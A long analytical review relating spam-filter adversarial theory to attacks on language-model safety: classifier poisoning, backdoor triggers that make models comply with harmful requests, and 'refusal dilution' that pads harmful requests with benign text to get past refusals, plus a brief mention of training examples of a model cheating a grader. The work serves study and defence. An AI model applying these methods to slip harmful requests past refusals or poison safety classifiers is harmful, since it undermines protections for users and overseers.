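Their other defence was to move the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, but spam may still score higher than ham. They trained a filter on half of the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam, and it classified only a moderate amount of ham as "unsure". But even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training mail, it classified almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have to sort out the spam themselves.

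### Safety classifiers that learn from jailbreaks

A company that retrains its safety classifiers on attacks seen in use takes on a similar risk. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it planned to detect new jailbreaks and improve its defences in response. Its report on those safeguards also describes rewards for people who report jailbreaks, monitoring of public forums and "rapid response options". Anthropic has since said that Fable 5's classifiers may change in response to feedback and real-world behaviour. Outsiders can therefore influence what such a system learns, though none of this means that anyone has poisoned these classifiers.

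Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested this on a method called Rapid Response. When defenders catch a new jailbreak, a language model writes variations of it, and the classifier trains on the variations. This lets the classifier learn quickly from a few examples, but it also multiplies anything an attacker plants in them. Huang and colleagues used only 18 corrupted jailbreaks to make the language model write harmless questions. These entered the training data as jailbreaks, poisoning about 1% of the 6,000 examples.

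When the attack targeted professional law, the poisoned classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about it. False positives averaged 4.7% across the subjects that the attacks didn't target. When the target was the multiple-choice format, the classifier blocked every multiple-choice question. This is the focused attack again, and its narrow target makes it harder to notice. The size of the effect on ordinary queries is less clear, because Huang and colleagues report false-positive rates of up to 88% with 1% poisoning but elsewhere 39 to 50% with 5% poisoning.

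The poisoning also caused false negatives. In one experiment, the poisoned classifier missed 96% of harmful queries that mentioned an unrelated, innocent topic. The topic had appeared only in safe training examples, so the classifier had learned it as a sign of safety. The attacker created this association through the training data, whereas a spammer running a good-word attack has to find words that the filter already associates with legitimate mail.

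One defence used a language model to inspect jailbreaks before they entered the pipeline. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Another replaced the model that wrote the variations with one trained to resist manipulation, which cut false positives on law questions from 98% to zero. But Huang and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and expected attackers who adapted to the defence to do better.

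Attackers can also exploit user feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that someone who can only write prompts and vote on the answers may change a model for all its users, if the developer trains on those votes. With hundreds of poisoned interactions, they taught small models false facts and insecure programming habits while barely affecting their general abilities. They didn't test refusal. In a typical experiment, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. Votes from millions of honest users might prevent such an attack, but only if the share of poisoned data is what matters.

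### Count and share

For a filter that counts words, the attack emails' share of the training mail often matters. In the SpamBayes example, 101 dictionary emails raised the score of a rare innocent word from 0 to 0.95. With a hundred times as much clean mail, the same 101 emails would raise it only to 0.17.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found a different pattern in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that made the models produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were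 not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

They found a similar result when they fine-tuned finished models. In one experiment, a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

One likely reason is that clean data contains nothing to contradict a backdoor's unusual trigger, whereas a dictionary attack has to outweigh all the real messages in which people used the same words innocently. Even in SpamBayes, the formula gives a word that occurs only in poisoned spam a score of 1 however much other mail there is, and the correction for rare words depends on how many messages contain the word, not on their share. So the results for spam filters and language models differ partly because the attacks differ.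 Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would help offset the extra clean data.

This gives defenders a reason to limit the number of examples an attacker can contribute, not only their share of the training data. Bursztein advises against letting a small group of users supply a large fraction of the data. That would help against an attempt to shift the whole filter, but 250 documents are a negligible fraction of a large model's training data. He also suggests capping the number of examples per user, which fits the new finding better, although an attacker can open many accounts. His third recommendation is to test each new classifier on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. This would catch a broad decline but miss a backdoor unless the set happened to include the trigger.

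Souly and colleagues' experiments don't show that 250 documents can disable refusal in a commercial model. Those documents taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor they tested, which made a model switch to German. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some survive in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But the poison in that study made up 0.1% of the data, roughly 30 to 600 times the share in Souly's experiments, and one of the two ways of writing the poisoned documents produced a much weaker backdoor.

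### When clean data strengthens the poison

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, adding clean data may be useless as a defence. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that in some cases it made the poison work. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name.

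With the poisoned lists alone, the number task and the name always occur together. The model can associate German with the task, which has no visible effect in an ordinary conversation about something else. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so the name becomes the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the German habit that the model shows is

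$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. The name is a small part of the prompt, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ could never exceed about 0.06, so a minimum count still matters.

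The experiments broadly fit this pattern. The model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the habit, even with 100,000 clean ones. In a training set of 30,000 examples, German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. Replacing the clean lists with unrelated instructions also eliminated the effect. But the regression doesn't account for another model, Gemma, which learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The language-model experiments only fine-tuned two small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in the initial training of a large model.

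Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect with examples of a model cheating on tasks to satisfy a grader, each paired with an instruction that asked for this. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed near its original level under a normal one.

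A defender who tested the cheating examples on their own could reasonably have concluded that they did little harm. Reject On Negative Impact tests a suspect message together with clean ones, but it checks one message at a time and looks for errors on ordinary mail, where a backdoor may cause none. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing data from different sources, defenders remove templates and tags that reveal where each training example came from, so that these can't become triggers, but they haven't tested this.

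## What did the theory of adversarial classification establish?

The experiments described so far tested particular attacks on particular filters, so they don't settle whether a designer could prepare a filter for padding that nobody has sent yet, or whether keeping the filter's weights secret would protect it. Starting in 2004, researchers tried to answer such questions by treating spam filtering as a game between a filter's designer and a spammer, with gains and losses for each. Their results all rest on assumptions about what the spammer knows and what he loses by changing a message, and some of those assumptions fit language models badly.

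### A filter that expects padding

In the game that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set out in *Adversarial Classification*, the attacker pays for every feature he changes and earns a reward for every spam message that gets through. The designer gains from correct verdicts, loses from wrong ones, and may also have to pay to measure features. Each side maximises its expected payoff:

$$U_{\text{attacker}}=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\,\big[u_A(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\big]$$

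$$U_{\text{filter}}=\sum_{(x,y)}P(x,y)\,\Big[u_C(C(A(x)),y)-\sum_i V_i\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original message, $y$ is its true class, $A(x)$ is the message after the attacker's changes, and $C$ is the filter's verdict. The attacker's and filter's payoffs for each verdict are $u_A$ and $u_C$. $W$ is how much the changes reduce the attacker's payoff, and $V_i$ is how much measuring feature $i$ reduces the filter's payoff, which is negligible for email. The attacker doesn't change legitimate mail.

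The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets his message under the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth to him. Finding that set exactly is hard in general, but he can approximate it as closely as he likes. If he can only add words, and every word costs the same, he starts with the words that lower the message's spam score most.

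For each message that would normally pass, the designer's adjusted filter then identifies the spam messages an attacker would have changed into exactly that message, and adds their probabilities to the message's own probability of appearing as spam. In the earlier example, adding two good words to "Cheap mortgage now!!!" lowered its score from 2.5 to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.0. Hardly any unaltered spam looks like the padded version, but a spammer who starts with the plain version would produce it. The adjusted filter therefore adds the plain message's frequency in spam to that of the padded message, and may block the padded message.

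Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the same public collection that Stern and colleagues used, with 481 spam messages, and let the attacker add up to 20 words to each. The ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when they were padded. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the padded ones. It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. When the attacker swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adjusted one missed 164.

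The near-perfect recovery depends on strong assumptions about the attacker. Lowd and Meek objected that this attacker knows everything about the original filter and plays optimally against it, yet doesn't know that the designer has adjusted it. Suppose the spammer in the mortgage example adds a third word at −1.0, which lowers the score to −0.5. An attacker playing the optimal strategy would never have added that word, so the adjusted filter finds no spam message that could have led to this one, makes no correction and delivers it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, noticed a similar problem with spammers who don't pad at all. The adjusted filter misses some of their spam that the ordinary filter would have caught, because it treats unpadded spam as unlikely.

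Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. In each round the attacker built a naive Bayes model of the current filter and attacked that model. The word-adding game never settled. The words that spammers had just used became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and after a round without them the words looked innocent again. The filter's payoff alternated between two values, but the adjusted filter beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round. Dalvi and colleagues could prove the existence of a stable pair of strategies only for a simplified game, where the attacker either can turn one message into another at a fixed penalty or cannot do so at all.

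### How much a yes or no gives away

A real spammer doesn't start with the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek therefore gave the attacker much less to work with. He has one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it accepts, he knows which features the filter uses, and he can send any message he likes to see the verdict. His aim is to find the cheapest message that passes:

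$$\text{minimum cost}=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0}\;\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^{a}|$$

The filter accepts a message $x$ when $c(x)=0$. The attacker would most like to send the message $x^a$, and the weight $a_i$ measures how undesirable it is to him to change feature $i$ by one unit. The question is whether he can always find an accepted message whose total weighted change from $x^a$ is within some factor $k$ of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the growth is polynomial, doubling the number of features multiplies the number of queries by at most a roughly fixed factor. Exponential growth can square the number instead, which soon makes the attack impractical.

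Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can do this against any linear filter, including naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters. If the features can take any numerical value, $k$ can be as close to 1 as the attacker likes. If each feature is either present or absent, like a word, and every change counts equally, $k$ is 2.

With numerical features, the proof uses binary search. As in the search for good words, the attacker first changes one message into the other, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature he changed must have some weight. He sets it halfway between its old and new values, checks the verdict, and repeats the process on the half that contains the flip. Ten queries locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original interval.

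The attacker can now construct a message whose distance $g$ from the threshold he knows, measured in units of the first feature's weight. He then changes one other feature at a time, by larger and larger amounts, until the verdict flips, and finds the exact point by halving again. A feature with weight $w_i$ flips the verdict after a change of $g/|w_i|$, so he can calculate the weight from the size of the change. Yes-or-no answers are therefore enough for him to learn the filter's weights to any precision, and each extra digit takes only a few more queries. Once he knows the weights, he needs to change only the feature with the most weight relative to the cost of changing it. Because the filter adds up its features, using any other feature would cost more for the same effect.

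This method doesn't work on a filter that records only whether words are present, because a word can't be partly added. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient way to do it is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know this about each word. He starts from the legitimate message, which passes the filter but doesn't advertise anything, and counts every difference between it and his ideal spam as a change. He undoes each change that turns out to be unnecessary, then looks for any two changes that he can replace with a single new one.

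Once the spammer can no longer replace two changes with one, his message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could also pass the filter, one of its changes would have to lower the score by more than some two of his combined, and he would already have made that swap.

In tests on the Hotmail filters, the messages the attacker found were usually within 17% of the minimum cost and never more than 50% above it, though a typical search took thousands of queries or more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from, which happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

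So secrecy delays an attacker who can query a linear filter, but it doesn't keep him out. This isn't true of every filter. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts exactly two messages, so an attacker who has one can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying nearly everything. Such a filter would be useless for email, but it shows that the theorem depends on the simple shape of a linear filter's threshold. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when a filter gives inconsistent answers or its owner retrains it during the search.

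### Which attack is which

These two games cover only attacks on a finished filter. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a scheme that also covers poisoning. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it doesn't. It violates integrity if it gets harmful inputs accepted, and availability if it causes so many errors, usually false positives, that the system stops being useful. The table classifies some familiar attacks under this scheme. The attack in the last cell is a hypothetical one from the 2010 paper.

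| | Harmful texts get through (integrity) | Harmless texts don't (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker influences training (causative)** | False "not spam" reports at Gmail | Dictionary emails |
| **Attacker only sends inputs (exploratory)** | Good-word attack | Spam sent in the victim's name, so that bounces and angry replies swamp her inbox |

Attacks also vary in how targeted they are. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate, since blocking any legitimate message serves the attacker. The focused attack belongs in the same cell but targets one email, a rival's bid.

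This classification proves nothing by itself, but it helps identify which defences are worth considering because it specifies the order in which the designer and attacker act. In an exploratory attack, the designer chooses how to train the filter, and the attacker then chooses what to send, perhaps after probing. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses some of the training data beforehand. Suppressing delivery error messages and blocking remote images makes probing harder but does not protect against poisoned training mail. Reject On Negative Impact screens training mail, so it does not address good-word attacks, which do not need to alter that mail.

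The 2010 paper also describes a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the attacker's costs or knowledge. A defender runs several filters side by side and weights each one's verdict by its past performance. In some versions of this setup, the combination's average loss approaches that of the best single filter in hindsight, even if an adversary picks every message. But the guarantee is only relative to those filters, so padding that gets past all of them also gets past the combination.

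### When the filter moves first

A mail provider has to deploy a filter before spammers can react to it. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) built this order into the training by treating it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. They assume that the sender can see the filter and will change his messages to minimise a combination of the loss from being blocked and a penalty for altering the message. The designer picks the filter weights that will work best after that response.

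In one version, the sender's loss rises in proportion to the spam score, and his best response is simple. He shifts each message directly against the filter's weights, and its score falls to

$$f(x')=f(x)-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\rho$ measures how expensive changes are. The designer allows for this by demanding a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. The formula also makes large weights a liability, since they give the sender a bigger drop in score when changes are equally expensive. This agrees with what Lowd and Meek found when they attacked the maximum entropy filter.

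Two other approaches were already available. In the first, the designer assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Spammers want sales, however, so this assumption can make a filter too pessimistic. In the second, the designer assumes that both sides move at the same time and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would benefit from changing its strategy alone. This is safe only if there is a single equilibrium and the spammer plays it without any information about the filter, but a spammer who can send test messages has such information.

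Brückner and Scheffer compared the approaches on four collections of email, training each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and testing it on later mail in chronological order. In three of the collections, which span roughly three to seven years, the better versions of the leader-follower filter beat ordinary training. In the fourth, which covers only a few months of 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Across all four, the best version was significantly better than logistic regression (the same kind of model as the maximum entropy filter) in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Compared with the filter that assumes simultaneous moves, it was significantly better in only 16 and significantly worse in 14.

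Most of the benefit came from expecting senders to change their messages at all, and very little from getting the order of moves right. On the collection tested with different amounts of training mail, the benefit shrank as the number of messages rose from 50 to 3,200. The later mail came from archives, so its spammers had been responding to whatever filters were in use at the time, not to the ones being tested. The experiment shows that planning for a reacting sender helps with the way spam really changed over time, which is a milder test than a spammer working against the filter itself.

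### Refusal dilution as a move in the game

Refusal dilution is an exploratory attack on integrity, meaning that it gets a harmful request answered without altering the model's training. As in Brückner and Scheffer's game, the developer moves first by releasing a model, and the attacker responds to it. But the developer can still change the model after release, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that companies often do this without announcing it. Someone who sends a long series of queries may therefore be testing more than one system, which is a nuisance for attackers and for researchers who want to reproduce a result.

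Barreno and colleagues gave the message "Request denied" as an example of feedback that lets an attacker map what a system accepts. A chatbot's user sees a refusal immediately, whereas a spammer has to arrange a way to learn what happened to his test message. Zhao and colleagues used refusals as feedback in their automated attack. A mail provider can suppress delivery errors, but a developer can hardly hide refusals, because people with harmless questions need to know that the model has declined to answer. Developers could instead watch for systematic probing, since they can see the queries from each account. Barreno and colleagues suggested looking for a sudden cluster of inputs close to the threshold, which may be a sign of such probing.

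Padding is less of a drawback for someone attacking a language model than for a spammer. In Dalvi and colleagues' test, each added word used up a twentieth of what a delivered message was worth. The customer also sees a spammer's padding and may be put off by it. No customer reads the padding in a request to a language model, and it doesn't make a useful answer any less useful. In the theory, an attacker stops when the burden of his changes outweighs the value of success. Someone padding a request has to pay for computing and wait for the answer, but those burdens will seldom be enough to stop him.

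### Where the assumptions fail

All these models of spam filtering assume that the attacker can directly set the features in a fixed list. Zhao and colleagues' measure of refusal along the refusal direction, the refusal component, is similar in that it is also a weighted sum, in this case of activations. In Qwen3-14B, the refusal component fell for harmful requests as the harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but barely changed for harmless requests.

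Lowd and Meek's theorem doesn't apply to a language model's refusal, because an attacker can choose the words of a prompt but not the activations they produce. A word's effect on the activations depends on the words around it, so a weight measured in one prompt may be wrong in the next. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this gap in their own setting, where they assumed that the attacker could construct a message with any features he wanted. Without that assumption, there is no proof either way about whether a modest number of queries will be enough.

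Refusal seems to be far from a sum of word weights. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares harmful prompts that contain alarming words with harmful prompts that don't. A Qwen model refused every prompt of both kinds, though this could hide a small effect, since refusals can't rise above 100%. Another model refused 66% of the prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without. Alarming words clearly do have some effect, because the Qwen model refused 59% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous and 8% of plain ones. But leaving them out of harmful prompts had far less effect than it would on the toy filter, which a spammer could get past every time by removing "cheap" and "mortgage" from his message.

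The theory also assumes that the same message always gets the same verdict. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models that reason before they answer. Whether a model refused depended partly on the reasoning it happened to write, and holding that reasoning fixed made the outcome much more predictable. In models trained to imitate a larger one, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. The model therefore writes some of the text that determines the verdict after the attacker has sent his message. This also makes binary search less reliable, because a single misleading answer sends the attacker into the wrong half of the search range. He can repeat each query, but the theorem's count of queries no longer holds.

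The cost of a change is harder still to carry over to language models. Dalvi and colleagues set it at one unit per word, and Brückner and Scheffer used the squared distance between the old message and the new one. These measures were rough even for spam, and Lowd and Meek remarked that deleting the product's name should cost more than deleting most other words. For a language model, distance is nearly meaningless as a measure of cost. Adding tens of thousands of harmless tokens takes a prompt very far from the original but may not sacrifice anything the attacker cares about, while changing one word of the request can make the answer worthless to him.

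Rando and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with research on jailbreaks. In image recognition, where much of the theory developed after spam, researchers could limit an attacker to changes too small to alter what the picture shows. Jailbreak prompts have no such natural limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Success is also harder to define. A spam message either reaches the inbox or doesn't, but many evaluations of jailbreaks count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of building defences on principled foundations while the attacker's goal and limits remain undefined.

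That conclusion is more of an obstacle for theorists than for attackers, who can use refusals as feedback without defining anything. It also applies less to dilution than to jailbreaks in general. Researchers can hold the harmful request fixed and vary only the amount of harmless text, as Zhao and colleagues did when they measured the refusal component. Developers can then measure how much harmless text an attacker must add before a model stops refusing, and compare that amount between models, even if attackers don't much mind adding it.

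## Does benign text weaken a language model's refusal in the same way?

Refusal dilution resembles a good-word attack because in both cases someone adds harmless text and leaves the harmful part unchanged. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used long stretches of harmless reasoning to get each of four commercial models to answer at least 94 of 100 harmful test requests. Newer models have since superseded all four. A success rate can't show whether the harmless text worked the way padding works on a spam filter, so they also looked inside open models, mainly Qwen3-14B, whose activations researchers can read.

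### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal component at the last token of the input:

$$R=h_{\text{last}}\cdot \hat{r}$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ holds the activations at that token, and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. They kept the surrounding prompt the same for every request and cut off the model's harmless reasoning at six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens.

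$R$ stayed close to zero in about the first 15 of the model's 40 layers. It became pronounced in later layers, where longer reasoning weakened it most, for both disguised and undisguised harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern. $R$ was steadier for harmless requests, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign that long reasoning affects a signal specific to safety. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the signal is probably already weak for harmless requests and has little room to fall.

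They then asked where the model directs its attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel and each compute their own weights over the earlier tokens. For every head, they calculated

$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\text{attention on the harmful request}}{\text{attention on the harmless part of the prompt}}$$

The ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, most clearly in layers 15 to 35. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as dilution, in which harmful tokens make up a shrinking fraction of what the model attends to.

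But extra tokens can't lower this ratio just by competing for attention. Suppose the harmful request gets 2% of a head's attention and the harmless part of the prompt gets 8%. If new reasoning takes nine-tenths of each, leaving 0.2% and 0.8%, the ratio is still one to four. For the ratio to fall, the head must also shift attention from the request to the rest of the prompt, which is closer to distraction than to dilution. Dilution may be happening too, but this ratio can't detect it. The attention measurements also stop at 4,000 tokens, while the refusal measurements go up to 47,000.

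Disabling six of the 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently with length weakened the refusal component more than disabling six heads at random. Among the 60, heads in layers 15 to 23 had more influence than those in later layers, so the process seems to begin well before the model determines its answer.

Refusal therefore depends on some heads whose attention shifts away from the harmful request, but the shift itself may not be what weakens refusal. A more direct test would restore those heads' attention to the request and check whether the model refuses again. Most of the internal evidence also comes from one modestly sized model, and automated judges decided which answers in the attack tests counted as harmful.

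### Longer is not always weaker

If added reasoning always diluted refusal, models should refuse less the longer they reason. Zhao and colleagues found that pattern in a preliminary test of the open model s1-32B, which complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning short, 51% at its usual length, and 80% when they encouraged it to reason longer. GPT-5-mini showed no such trend. Their jailbreak worked on 72%, 76% and 68% of 50 requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, a spread of only four requests.

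Reasoning can also protect a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had refused harmful requests and pushed its activations away from refusal. The push reversed 39% of the refusals when the model's original reasoning stayed in the context, 70% when they deleted that reasoning, and 94% when they let the model write new reasoning during the push. The content of the reasoning evidently matters as well as its length, because a thousand tokens on why a request is dangerous give the model grounds to refuse that a thousand tokens of arithmetic don't.

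In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of padding much more widely. They gave four models agent tasks, which take several steps and use tools such as web search. The tasks came with detailed instructions, so that any failure would be due to the padding rather than the difficulty. The table shows the results of adding up to 200,000 random tokens after the task.

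| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most they tried |

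(The two figures for Grok are there because Hadeliya and colleagues give its final refusal rate as about 10% in one place and as half the original rate in another.)

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is cautious or confused. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok refused less often but could no longer complete any of the harmless tasks. This isn't clear evidence of refusal dilution, and an attacker gains little from a model that can't complete tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are just as hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than at 200,000, while its task performance continued to decline.

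The *LongSafety* benchmark (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to give a clearer answer. It paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words and tested 16 models, most of them from 2024. Every model gave safe answers less often with the document than without it. The drop ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate of safe answers fell from 74% to 13%.

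Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A model given a document had to answer safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, but a model given no document had to answer safely only once. This difference can't explain most of Llama's decline. If Llama had still been safe 74% of the time in each position, it would have passed both tests at least 48% of the time, even if its failures never coincided.

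These documents also weren't neutral, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with padding. Workers had found them by searching for terms such as "drug trafficking", then written instructions for them. When Lu and colleagues compared related documents with unrelated ones and with random words of the same length, all four models they tested were least safe with the related documents. Dilution wouldn't produce that result, because unrelated text should dilute a request at least as well. A related document can supply material for a harmful answer, or make the instruction seem like a normal question about the text.

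The models also responded differently to length. Lu and colleagues cut documents to between 100 and more than 8,000 words, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and its smaller version dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then hardly changed, which relevance seems to explain better than length. Unrelated text and random words reduced the Llama models' safety nearly as much as related text did, so dilution could still explain their results.

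All these models are old by now. A test that included models from late 2026 found almost no effect, but it used them to judge harmful requests and didn't measure whether they refused to answer. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Padding harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of benign text got at most 5% of the requests that a judge had flagged past it. Five of the judges changed their verdicts on roughly 5 to 9% of inputs when Li and colleagues sent the same text again, so for those judges even a 5% effect is within the noise.

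Li and colleagues nevertheless call this null result weak, because hardly any of the requests were borderline. The sixth judge, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text, so each request's distance from the threshold is easy to measure. Of the 79 requests that Jev blocked, only five were within 0.2 of the threshold. Li and colleagues had tried to add borderline cases from another collection, but those questions were so blunt that Jev placed them even further from the threshold, at an average of 0.87 compared with 0.71. Lowd and Meek's attacker avoided this problem by testing words on a message that the filter only just blocked.

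There is little evidence about refusal itself in the newest models. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with harmful requests, both in single messages and over several turns. Over several turns, it did about as well as Mythos 5 had. Such conversations can be long, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of harmless text because the earlier turns may lead up to the harmful request.

### Neutral text in a sum and in an average

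Whether neutral text should have any effect depends on how a system combines its evidence. A naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of the words in a message. If a spammer pads "Cheap mortgage now!!!" with a thousand words of weight zero, the total is still 2.5 and the filter still blocks it. To lower the total, he has to find words with negative weights.

A system that averages word weights is easier to beat. If "cheap" has a weight of 1.0, "mortgage" 1.5 and "now" zero, the mean is 0.83. If the filter blocks any message with a mean above 0.3, adding six neutral words lowers the mean to 0.28 and gets the message through, even though none of those words is typical of legitimate mail.

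One line of algebra connects the two cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i>t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-t)>0$$

Comparing an average with a threshold $t$ is the same as subtracting $t$ from every word's weight and comparing the sum with zero. In the example, each neutral word now counts for −0.3, so averaging has made it a good word. It takes the message nearly a fifth of the way to the threshold, while the average good word in Lowd and Meek's filters took a message only about 2% of the way. The attacker no longer needs a list of good words or any test messages, because any text that scores below the threshold will work. The simplest activation probes take a mean over tokens, so they share this weakness.

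Neutral text can pull an average towards zero but, unlike good words, never below it, so it is useless against a threshold of zero or less.

### How far attention behaves like an average

A language model computes something in between. Attention is an average, but a weighted one, and the model can give harmful tokens more weight than their number would suggest. It does this by assigning each token a score and converting the scores into shares with a function called softmax. If $n$ harmful tokens each score $a$ points higher than $m$ neutral ones, their combined share of a head's attention is

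$$\frac{n\,e^{a}}{n\,e^{a}+m}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens and 2,000 neutral ones. If all tokens score equally, the harmful ones get about 1% of the attention, just as in a plain average. If each harmful token scores 5 points higher, it counts as much as 148 neutral tokens, and the 20 together get about 60%. A head that has learned to pick out harmful requests can therefore still give them much of its attention when there is a lot of padding.

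However, a fixed advantage only postpones the dilution. With 47,000 neutral tokens, the same 20 harmful ones get 6% of the attention, and with 200,000 they get 1.5%. To keep their 60% with 200,000 neutral tokens, they would need an advantage of 9.6. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if the scores have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in a standard transformer, any single token's share must approach zero as the text grows. The theorem doesn't give a length at which a real model stops refusing. It also describes single heads, while a model has hundreds of them and can copy information about a request forward to later tokens.

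This does not have to be true of every language model. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of tokens, so that the advantage of higher-scoring tokens grows with the length of the text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can keep attention concentrated on a few tokens, however long the text is.

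Some models have no attention. Falcon-Mamba, for example, updates a running state with each token. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba too. They trained a detector on the model's activations to recognise harmful prompts, and it still fired after they appended 256 sentences. This single test measured the detector rather than the model's own refusals, but it is a reason not to explain everything about refusal through attention.

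### Dilution measured in safety classifiers

The best evidence for dilution in the strict sense comes from safety classifiers. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages and gave them to 15 open classifiers, at total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. The average share of harmful texts they caught fell from 76% to 25%. Their ability to recognise harmless texts fell by only about 1 percentage point, so the drop wasn't simply due to random guessing.

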